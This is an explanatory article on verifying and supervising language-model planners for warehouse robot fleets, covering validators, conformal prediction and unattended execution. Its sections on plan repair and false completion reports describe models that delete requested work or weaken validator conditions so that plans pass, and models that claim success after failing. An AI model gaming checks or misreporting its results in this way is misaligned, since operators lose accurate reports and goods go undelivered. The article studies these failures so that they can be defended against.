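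In a separate run, the path planner reported "All agents arrived" while robot 0, which the operator had included in the request, was still at its starting position. During replanning, the software had removed robot 0 from the list it used to check arrivals, so the message was true only of the robots still on the list. The system's final chat record marked the mission as unsuccessful, so an operator who read that far would have learned of the failure.

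The study covers selected runs on one map, and its formation cases don't show how often such faults occur. The simulator also gave the robots their positions, which a real robot has to estimate. To count a delivery as complete, the test required only that the same robot come within 1.5 metres of the pickup point and later within 1.5 metres of the drop-off point. R2 could therefore drive to A4-07, find no pallet, continue to dock 2 and still get credit for a delivery.

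### What each validator guarantees

Validators differ in what they can establish before the robots move, and each guarantee depends on assumptions.

| Validator | What a pass guarantees | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Format schema | Every step uses a permitted action with the required fields | The permitted actions and fields suit the robots |
| Precondition check | Each step is possible in the modelled state left by the steps before it | The starting facts and action descriptions match the floor |
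| Temporal-logic check | No order of events that the plan allows breaks a written rule | The formulas match what people intended, and the model of the plan includes every relevant event |
| Simulation | The plan worked in the simulated runs | The simulator behaves like the floor, and the runs include the conditions that matter |

Precondition checks need little code or computing time. The one in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is about 250 lines of Python and typically took 0.008 milliseconds per plan. It blocked 206 impossible actions, such as picking up an object before finding it, in tests with small openly available models in a simulated home. With the check, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards.

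On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, the check removed redundant steps and made more of the smaller models' plans executable, but it didn't make the plans more likely to achieve the goal. This is unsurprising, because such a check compares each step with the rules for actions and has no access to what the person wanted. It would stop R1 from lifting a pallet before reaching the slot, but it wouldn't stop R2 from delivering P-203.

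Some rules concern the whole course of a plan. Temporal logic can express them with operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The rule that a robot must never enter a closed aisle is:

G (closed(a) → ¬enter(r, a))

This means that at every moment, if aisle a is closed, robot r does not enter it. Engineers can write the same rule for a closed exit. A rule about order uses U:

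¬enter(R2, aisle 4) U leave(R1, aisle 4)

R2 must stay out of aisle 4 until R1 has left.

Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, built a validator that checks such rules. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates each safety rule into a formula, and an expert confirms the translation.
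2. Software turns the formula into a small state machine with a "violation" state.
3. It turns the plan into another state machine, which covers every order in which the robots could start and finish their steps.
4. It searches the two together for a path that reaches the violation state.
5. If it finds one, it sends that sequence of events back to the language model, which revises the plan.

If the two-pallet plan had no "enter_after" field, for example, the search would find a sequence in which R2 enters the aisle while R1 is still inside. A single simulated run might not show this if R1 happened to leave quickly.

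Lim and colleagues tested the method on robot assembly jobs that GPT-5 planned, with 20 trials per scenario and at most five repairs per trial. The model working alone received the same safety rules in ordinary language.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied, model alone | Rules satisfied, with validator | Average repairs | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 s |
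| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 s |

Twenty trials with three rules can't produce the 75.93% figure. It matches 41 out of 54, or 18 trials with three rules, so two trials may be missing. The improvement is still large in the other two scenarios. The score stayed below 100% because GPT-5 couldn't always turn the feedback into a correct plan. The validator can reject a plan that GPT-5 fails to fix, so the score understates how well it protects the robots.

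The size of the search is a bigger problem. Going from two robots to four, and adding more parts and rules, increased the number of states from 170 to 14,618. Using this method to search every order of events for a hundred robots seems hopeless, but it could still suit the few robots that share an aisle.

The guarantee also depends on the facts in the model, so this rule, like the PDDL validator, does not catch a closure missing from the model. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a plan can pass formal verification while relying on stale observations or physically impossible movements. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies plans for software agents and then monitors them as they run, reports no rule violations in its tests. But its verification assumes that every tool behaves as described, and people still have to validate the rules by hand.

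Simulation can reveal problems that nobody wrote a rule for. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run equipment such as conveyors. It connects each program to a simulated plant, across 100 tasks in motion control and material handling. Without extra verification, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 25% of hard ones. The benchmark separately counts programs that pass the initial check of format and connections but then fail the task or violate safety. For the two pallets, engineers would learn little from a simulation that always puts P-202 in the slot, so they should also run it with the slot empty.

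### Training a planner to follow safety rules

Developers can also use a validator during training, so that the model breaks fewer rules. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this in four PDDL domains. One was Ferry, in which a boat carries cars between places and must not be overloaded. For each domain, the model first learned from 500 problems with correct solutions. It then attempted another 500, and software scored its plans using VAL, a standard PDDL validator. Unreadable plans scored lowest, followed by plans that broke a safety rule, plans with an impossible step and plans that missed the goal. Successful plans scored highest.

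On 50 new problems per domain, the average success rate of Qwen3-14B rose from 1% before training to 87% after the first stage and 95.5% after the second. One of the 200 plans it produced after the second stage broke a safety rule. When the researchers stated the problems in ordinary language instead of PDDL, success fell to 84%, and 4% of plans broke a safety rule. Warehouse operators also write in ordinary language, so a site's results may be closer to these.

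The test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems, so the results don't show whether the model would obey an unfamiliar kind of rule. Training also can't replace the validator, since even one unsafe plan in 200 is too many for a busy site. The trained model's average success rose to 97.5%, with few retries, when software returned validation errors and let it try again. The untrained model reached only 25% with the same help.

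Asking the model to criticise its own plan is a poor substitute. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it during review.

### Repairs that drop part of the request

A fleet that stands still obeys every "never" rule and passes every collision check. Software that edits a plan until it passes may therefore delete the difficult part of a job, because that is often the easiest way to remove an error.

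Suppose a checker finds that the two-pallet plan takes two pallets from a slot with room for one. The repair program deletes R2's step, and the new plan passes. R1 delivers P-201, the fleet software correctly reports that every step is complete, and the truck leaves without P-202. Adding the goal as a rule, F aboard(P-201) ∧ F aboard(P-202), would make the edited plan fail the check, as long as the repair program can't also edit the goal.

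Many repairs to a plan are harmless. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that inserts missing steps, such as driving to an object before grasping it, and then checks the revised plan against the goal and the safety rules. Even deleting part of a plan can be safe. In the Innopolis system, the rule for duplicate pickups removes the extra robot, and the other robot still makes the delivery.

Whether a destination can be moved safely depends on the job. When two robots in the Innopolis simulation had the same drop-off point, the software moved their goals 0.75 metres to either side, and both stayed inside the permitted zone. In another run, the path planner replaced a blocked goal with a free cell nearby. That left robot 3 almost two metres from its place in a formation with a tolerance of half a metre. The formation software stopped, but the program running the mission detected this only when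 the step timed out.

A repair can also weaken the check. In *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), a language model writes the conditions that a validator uses to check the plan. If the high-level plan fails, the model can write an updated list of conditions. This makes sense if the original conditions were wrong, but the model could make a bad plan pass by removing a condition it couldn't meet, such as "the exit is open".

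It is safer to keep the conditions where the planner can't change them. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) treats a model's repair as a proposal that must pass fixed checks before it becomes part of the mission. Those checks should test whether the plan fulfills the request, as well as whether it is safe. Lim and colleagues report only how many safety rules the repaired plans satisfied, so it's unclear whether those plans would still have produced the whole product.

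### False completion reports

A model may report success when the job has failed. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot to swap the positions of a mug and a cube. The software reported to the model whether each grasp and placement had worked. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 completed 75.5% of its 306 attempted swaps but reported success every time. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success in some failed runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 had no failed runs.

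The system stored these reports, including the false ones, as memories for later tasks. Shaji and colleagues suspect that this is why memory didn't reliably improve success. A warehouse could have a similar problem if software updated the stock record from a model's report. The record would then show P-202 at dock 2, and people would look in the wrong place.

Newer models also make false reports. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated homes. The models saw only images from the robot's viewpoint and had to end each task with a report. Software then compared the report with the true state of the simulation. Reports were false in 54% of GPT-5.4's episodes and 24.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Across the ten models studied most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress.

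This was a harsh test because the models had no direct signal of whether an action had worked, whereas real robots usually provide some. Adding feedback about failed actions reduced false reports of success but didn't reliably prevent them. When the researchers added warnings that an object was too far away or a path was blocked, Gemini's rate of false reports fell by 9.2 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's fell by only 3.6 and stayed above 50%.

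Using another language model to check the report may not solve the problem, and a scan at the dock is much more reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared software agents' claims with the state of the system. On one set of tasks, false claims of success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion. Language models acting as judges missed many of these false claims because they took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success.

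### Comparing the outcome with the original command

The remedy for both dropped tasks and false reports is to keep the original command and compare it with the plan the robots carried out and with the measured outcome. Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately, along with any goals the software changed. A warehouse should do the same for pallets, since the operator cares more about which pallets arrive than about which robots carry them.

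If a repair deleted R2's step at 13:31, the comparison could look like this:

| | P-201 | P-202 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Aboard the truck at dock 2 by 14:00 | Aboard the truck at dock 2 by 14:00 |
| Original plan | R1 carries it | R2 carries it |
| Executed plan | R1 carries it | No robot carries it |
| Measured at 13:45 | Aboard the truck | No scan at the dock |
| Status | Complete | Outstanding |

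Ordinary code can find the outstanding pallets by subtracting one set from another:

outstanding = requested − confirmed = {P-201, P-202} − {P-201} = {P-202}

A pallet should count as confirmed only if a scanner reads its label as staff load it, because a robot's position doesn't show what it is carrying. The list of requested pallets should come from the operator's command and stay fixed unless the operator changes it. If a language model extracted the pallet numbers from the command, the operator should see them before the robots start. Otherwise, the software may compare the outcome with a misreading of the request.

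The comparison is most useful if it also runs after every repair. At 13:31, code could have found that no robot was assigned to P-202, leaving 18 minutes to find the pallet and get a robot to it. Running the comparison only when R1's pallet was aboard at 13:45 would have left four minutes.

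## Planning when instructions, stock and outcomes are uncertain

A planner can often avoid a last-minute search for P-202 by allowing for doubt before the robots leave. The two-pallet job involves four kinds of uncertainty:

- Intent: which two pallets did the operator mean, and is one pallet on time better than two pallets late?
- State: are both pallets really in slot A4-07?
- Outcome: will R1 lift its pallet at the first attempt, and how long will the trip take?
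- Demand: will an urgent order arrive at 13:40 and need the same robots?

Distinguishing these kinds of uncertainty helps because they have different remedies. The operator can clarify the intent by answering a question, and a scan can establish the current state and correct a wrong stock record. No one can know the outcome or the demand in advance, so the plan needs some slack for them.

### A formal model of hidden facts

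The standard mathematical description of such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Partially observable" means that the planner has to infer the state from sensors and records. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A POMDP consists of:

- S, the possible states, such as "both pallets are in A4-07"
- A, the possible actions, including those that only gather information, such as scanning a slot
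- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a changes state s into state s′
- Ω, the possible observations, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s, which is negative for delays and missed trucks

The planner keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation, it updates the belief:

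b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the planner puts the chance that both pallets are in the slot at 40%, and the chance that only one is there at 60%. A camera then shows one pallet. It would show one pallet 90% of the time if only one were there, and 20% of the time if both were there, because one can hide the other. The new probability that both are there is:

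(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

A solution to a POMDP is a policy, which gives an action for every belief the planner might reach. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

This framework can represent all four uncertainties at once, but nobody can solve it exactly for a working fleet because the number of possibilities grows too fast. With three actions, two possible observations and five decisions in a row, a policy has to specify an action for 31 different histories, so there are 3<sup>31</sup>, or about 600 trillion, policies. Good algorithms can discard most of these, but a real warehouse problem is much larger than this example. If the stock record for each of 300 slots may be right or wrong, there are 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible states, without counting the robots.

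### Branches, buffers, scans and new plans

Practical planners use simpler substitutes. One is the contingency branch, an alternative course of action written into the plan in advance. In the two-pallet job, R1 reaches the slot at about 13:34. If its camera shows only one pallet, the branch could keep R2 out of the aisle and alert staff to look for P-202. Without the branch, R2 would detect the problem at about 13:37, leaving staff about three fewer minutes to respond. But ten independent yes-or-no surprises have 1,024 combinations, so it makes sense to write branches only for surprises that are fairly likely, disruptive and detectable early enough to act on.

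A time buffer is spare time before a deadline. The two-robot plan has a ten-minute buffer. Past deliveries can show whether that is enough. For example, if 95 of the last 100 similar jobs finished no more than eight minutes late, an eight-minute buffer would have covered 95% of them. Keeping the spare time at the end is generally better than padding every step, because the steps rarely all run late together. Buffers help with slow trips and urgent orders, but they leave robots and dock space idle when nothing goes wrong.

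The planner can also gather information first, for instance by sending a colleague to check the slot, but this is worthwhile only if the answer could change the plan. If the truck will take whatever is there and the robots have nothing else to do, they may as well go to the slot without checking first.

Replanning doesn't require a list of possible surprises in advance. The planner commits to the next stretch of work, observes the result and computes a new plan, which can include orders that have just arrived. However, it can respond only to what the sensors detect, and it can't recover time already lost, such as when a robot has driven a loaded pallet into a dead end and has to drive back out.

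None of these methods would detect that the operator meant a different pallet, so the robots could carry the wrong one to dock 2 on schedule.

### When a question is worth the time

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the plan includes a wrong pallet, and that correcting the mistake would take 20 minutes. Acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.30 × 20 = 6 minutes. If a question takes the operator 2 minutes to read and answer, the robot should ask. More generally, asking is worthwhile when:

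p × L > c

Here p is the probability of an error, L is the time the error would waste and c is the time it takes to ask the question. If an error would waste 20 minutes and asking takes 2, the robot should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 10%.

This calculation assumes the operator always answers correctly. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking takes 2 + 0.10 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, still less than 6. Asking also takes longer when one person has to answer for a whole site, because human attention is limited.

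A deadline can make the average misleading. The two-robot plan has time for a 2-minute question, but a 20-minute correction could make a pallet miss the truck. If the next truck leaves a day later, the delay L is 1,440 minutes, and the question is worth asking even if the chance of an error is only 0.2%.

The hardest number to obtain is p, the chance of an error. If a model estimates it at 5% when it is really 30%, the expected loss appears to be 1 minute, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

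### Models' estimates of their own success

Confidence estimates are calibrated if they match the success rate over many cases, so that about 80% of the missions given an 80% chance of success do succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. After a model attempted a task, a separate copy of that model inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

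| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The scores in the last column are the more serious problem, since guessing would score 50%. Engineers can correct a model that is always too optimistic by comparing its past estimates with past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this correction removed almost all of the average error. But a corrected model could give every task a 35% chance of success, which would be right on average but wouldn't help anyone decide which plan to question.

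Asking the models for estimates at a different time didn't help much. Estimates made before the work began seemed slightly better at separating successes from failures, though the differences could be due to chance. During the work, the confidence of GPT and Claude usually fell, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Consulting several models didn't really help either. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

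Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failed tasks rated at least 70% from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost per review. A warehouse could similarly ask a model to find reasons a plan might fail, although 45% is still far too high for it to rely on these reviews.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It is more optimistic about using confidence scores to rank tasks by risk, but warns against reading them as probabilities without correction. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes estimating success from signals across a whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were, and reports gains on several kinds of task. This seems more promising than asking the agent for a confidence score, because most earlier training methods calibrated confidence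 in single answers rather than in the eventual success of a long task, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out.

Evidence from robot planning is more limited. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tested Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on planning for a simulated robot. Before it was trained for the task, the model gave high confidence to a wrong action in every test question. A leading 2026 model would surely do better, but none of these studies tested one on warehouse missions. Until one does, it is safer to assume that a planner's confidence scores need correction.

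### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even if the scores aren't calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. The paper describes the robot's surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) but doesn't try to solve it. KnowNo is meant to make the robot choose correctly in a given share of cases while asking for as little help as possible.

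For a single decision, KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which option is right and reads the probability it assigns to each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.
3. Before deployment, people label the right option in a set of calibration cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
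4. The software sorts the scores and uses them to set a threshold. In a new case, it keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold. These options form the prediction set.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person, who picks an option or stops the job.

With N calibration cases and a permitted error rate of ε, the software takes the k-th smallest score:

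k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean "round up". With 19 cases and a 10% error rate, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

Now suppose that aisle 4 also holds a third pallet, P-203, and that the operator's message doesn't make clear which two should go.

| Option | Confidence | In the prediction set? |
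|---|---|---|
| A: P-201 and P-202 | 0.46 | Yes |
| B: P-201 and P-203 | 0.31 | Yes |
| C: P-202 and P-203 | 0.12 | No |
| D: P-201 only | 0.07 | No |
| E: An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the operator wants P-202 or P-203. A system that picked the highest-scoring option would have taken P-202 without asking.

Choosing the 18th score gives the right option an 18 in 20 chance of reaching the threshold, provided the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 20, and the right option reaches the threshold whenever that score is among the lowest 18. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, though a worse model produces larger sets and more questions.

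The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. A particular set of 19 cases has about an 8% chance of giving a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, which made them 99% sure of reaching their target. Labelling the cases took about 1.5 hours for single decisions and 4 hours for sequences. Small sets also limit how strict the target can be. For a 1% error rate, 19 cases give k = 20, but there is no 20th score, so at least 99 cases are needed.

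### Extending the guarantee to a whole mission

A mission involves several decisions, so a 90% guarantee for each one isn't enough. If ten decisions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the mission would succeed only about 35% of the time. The decisions also affect one another. Each action changes the situation in which the robot makes its next choice, so the cases are no longer the independent draws from one source that the method requires.

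Ren and colleagues solved this by treating each complete sequence of decisions as one calibration case. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score = 1 − min<sub>t</sub> (confidence in the right option at step t)

If the model's confidence in the right option is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.35 over three steps, the score is 0.65, which is one minus the lowest confidence. The software sets the threshold from these sequence scores and applies it at every step. If the right option passes at the weakest step, it passes at all the others too, so the guarantee covers the whole mission. But the threshold is usually lower, so more wrong options pass, which leads to more questions.

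### What the robots achieved

The researchers first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions with vague phrases such as "a few blocks". They compared it with several alternatives, including a "simple set" method that adds options, starting with the most confident, until their combined confidence reaches a cutoff. KnowNo's success rate was the closest overall to the 85% target.

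They then ran two experiments with physical robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food over several steps according to preferences that a person had only partly stated. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received single requests, some ambiguous or potentially unsafe. The researchers tuned the simple method to match KnowNo's planning success, so the main difference is how often the robot asked for help under each method.

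| Test | Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

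Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced help by 10–24% overall. These seem to be percentage points, since the paper reports a drop from 72% to 58% in the physical tests as 14%. The robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, and a warehouse would gain very little if nearly every mission needed a person. These results come from PaLM 2, a 2023 model, and a better one should need less help.

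KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action, but not failed grasps or objects missing from the description that the model received. In the kitchen experiments, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

### Prediction sets for robot teams

Treating a team as a single robot that makes one joint choice soon creates too many options to manage, as it does in path finding. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a method in which the robots choose one after another. Each robot's language model receives the task and all the choices made so far, then scores that robot's possible actions. Software builds a separate prediction set for each robot, so the operator knows which robot needs help.

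A team of 15 robots with 28 possible actions each has 28<sup>15</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, joint choices. If the robots choose in turn, they need only 15 × 28 = 420 scores. Calibration works as in the multi-step version of KnowNo, except that the sequence includes every robot's decision at every time step. If a robot's set contains more than one option, the team can first try choosing again in a different order before asking a person. This resolved the uncertainty in two of five selected cases with three robots.

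The researchers tested S-ATLAS on 110 household missions with 1, 3, 10 or 15 simulated robots. They turned off the reordering step in these tests.

| Model | Success target | Measured success | Decisions needing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 94.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 96.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90% | – | 8.9% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95% | – | 15.6% |
| Llama 2-7B | 90% | – | 25% |
| Llama 2-7B | 95% | – | 40% |

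The method met its targets, and the stronger model produced far fewer questions. But even a 4.4% question rate would mean about seven questions per mission if 15 robots made ten decisions each.

In a separate comparison with two robots and Llama 3-8B, S-ATLAS needed help with 8% of decisions at the 90% target, while the version that made joint choices needed help with 30%. S-ATLAS also planned in 4 minutes, compared with 24 for the joint version. The experiments tested whether the team could interpret its instructions. They assumed that the robots knew where everything was, that nothing changed unexpectedly and that every action worked, so they did not test whether the team could cope with a busy floor.

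In the later paper *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B to produce smaller prediction sets, so that it would ask fewer questions. Training penalized the model when a wrong action reached the threshold alongside the right one, since this would trigger a question. At a 95% target, the model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training and 100% before any training. Nearly half of the missions required no help. The test used a grid with only 6 × 6 open cells and six possible actions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a warehouse robot would need help, but the training method could work there too.

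*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that judges possible actions before the robot moves. This brings the method closer to physical skills than in KnowNo, which relied on a written description of the scene.

KnowNo did worse on a harder test. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair with an ambiguous and a clear version. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 800 of the tasks with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. The systems typically asked for help almost never or almost always, whether or not the task was ambiguous. Prompting the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate results.

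This result suggests that a robot can meet a statistical target and still ask for help at the wrong times. It doesn't disprove the mathematics behind KnowNo's guarantee, because the study measured whether the prediction set contained keywords from the intended action, while option E can also satisfy the guarantee. KnowNo did much better when Ivanova and colleagues repeated the test on its original, simpler tasks. Developers should therefore check the method on instructions as messy as the ones their operators write.

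### Conditions that can break the guarantee

The most important assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases, including in how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the quantization and temperature of eight small models after calibration. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the leading option.

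On a set of multiple-choice questions with a 90% target, the prediction set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. When they didn't, it contained the right answer 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The drop was sometimes small and varied a lot between models and question sets, so engineers can't apply a standard correction.

In the pallet example, halving the temperature would change the two leading scores from 0.46 and 0.31 to about 0.64 and 0.29. P-203 would barely exceed the threshold of 0.28, and a slightly larger change would push it below the threshold and remove the question. Engineers should recalibrate whenever they change the model, its settings or the prompt. If they can't control the settings, they can calibrate for each likely combination and use the most cautious threshold, though this would lead to more questions.

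The mix of jobs matters too. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds on average and may fail for particular groups. Suppose 90% of a site's missions are routine and 99% of those are right, while only 45% of the rare missions are right. The overall rate is 93.6%, which meets a 90% target even though most of the rare missions are wrong. If a busy season raises the share of rare missions to 30%, the overall rate drops to 82.8%.

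Some methods detect or allow for such changes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares each new case with earlier ones and raises a warning when the differences accumulate. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a generative model to create data for the new conditions and adds a margin for error, which preserved the guarantee in simulation. It doesn't yet handle changes the robot itself causes in its surroundings. These could be common in a fleet, where a more cautious robot changes the traffic for the others. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem by working out when a guarantee still holds after the robots' safety margins change.

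Planners don't always fail when conditions change. *CoFineLLM* tested its planner on a smaller grid with different objects, and the planner still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions. The calibration on the old grid didn't guarantee this result.

KnowNo also depends on the operator answering correctly. The operator may not know which pallet the customer needs, or may be choosing between two options that are both based on a wrong stock record. If the robot asks for help in half of its missions and the operator answers wrongly 10% of the time, a 90% success rate could fall to about 85%. Wrong answers during calibration are just as harmful, because they distort the threshold for every later mission.

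Finally, the method needs a confidence score for each option, which a service that returns only text does not provide. One method in AmbiK instead generates several answers and measures how often each appears and how similar they are. But repeated sampling takes more computing and can miss the right answer. When Ren and colleagues asked a model the same question with 20 different prompts, in some cases it never chose the right option, which therefore scored zero.

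### One hundred wrong missions

Even when every assumption holds, a 95% target allows about 5% of missions to go wrong, or about 100 at a site that runs 2,000. In some of these, the prediction set contains several wrong options, so the robot asks a person, who can stop the job. In the others, the set contains a single wrong option, and the robot acts on it without asking.

A stricter target reduces the number of errors but raises the number of questions. The results for *CoFineLLM* show how steep this trade-off can be:

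| Success target | Wrong missions allowed in 2,000 | Steps needing help | Missions with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 300 | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 200 | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 100 | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 80 | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The target also counts every error equally, whether a robot brings the wrong pallet of bottled water or puts a leaking drum beside a walkway. A site can set a stricter target for dangerous goods, but it then has to calibrate those missions separately. For a 1% error rate, it needs at least 99 labelled missions with dangerous goods, which a small site might take months to collect.

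## How unreviewed plans go wrong during execution

A wrong plan that passes every automated check goes straight to the robots unless a person reviews it. The damage depends largely on how soon a person or monitoring system detects the error.

### The two-pallet job with nobody watching

Suppose nobody reviews the plan for the two pallets or watches the robots carry it out. Suppose also that both pallets are in slot A4-07 after all, because the slot holds two and its capacity entry was out of date. The planner's only wrong assumption is again that the east exit of aisle 4 is open, so it sends R1 and R2 through the aisle from west to east, one minute apart. If a move fails, the fleet software requests a new plan from the planner. Another robot, R4, is busy with an unrelated job.

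| Time | Event | Sign of trouble | Who or what could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | A supervisor logs the closure of the east exit | The planner's map still shows the exit as open | Code that compares the map with the closure log |
| 13:30 | R1 and R2 set off | Their route uses a closed exit | A validator with the closure log, or a person looking at the route |
| 13:35 | R1 stops at the barrier with P-201, and R2 lifts P-202 behind it | R1 is standing still with an unfinished order | Fleet software, or a person watching the floor map |
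| 13:36 | The planner uses the same map and sends R1 to the east exit again | The same move fails twice in the same place | Code that counts repeated failures |
| 13:38 | R1 is due at dock 2 | The dock scanner has read no label | Dock staff, or a timer on the expected arrival |
| 13:41 | R4 enters from the west to reach a slot further along and stops behind R2 | Three robots are standing still in one aisle | Traffic software, or anyone walking past |
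| 14:00 | The truck leaves without either pallet | The order is incomplete | Everyone |

The first sign appeared 20 minutes before the operator typed the request. Acting on it would have added only two minutes, because the western route is longer. Based on the earlier timings, R2 had to be heading back west by 13:44 for both pallets to make the truck, or by 13:49 for one of them. A person who noticed R1 at 13:35 would still have had nine minutes to send R2 back in time for both. After 13:41, someone would also have had to move R4 first.

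None of the early signs looks serious by itself. Robots stop for obstacles all day, and a pallet that reaches the dock a few minutes late is usually harmless. The closure log, the robots' status messages and the dock scanner also belong to different systems, so software has to combine their data before anyone can tell that the truck is at risk.

### Plans that outlast their facts

The map was already wrong when the planner wrote this plan. A plan can also start out correct and become wrong during the job, for instance if the supervisor closes the exit at 13:32. In both cases, the robot arrives on schedule and meets something the plan didn't allow for.

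*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models cope with surprises during execution, using a real wheeled robot in an office. The models gave the robot high-level commands, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or messaging a person. Six models each attempted six delivery tasks five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average completion rate of 40%, while three people steering the same robot remotely averaged 95%.

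In one task, the person waiting for the delivery had moved away from the spot marked on the map. The robot's camera could show this, and the model had to ask where the person was or keep looking. All six models failed in all five runs, while people doing the same task always succeeded. The models date from 2025 and five runs per task is a small sample, but 30 failures in 30 runs are hard to attribute to chance.

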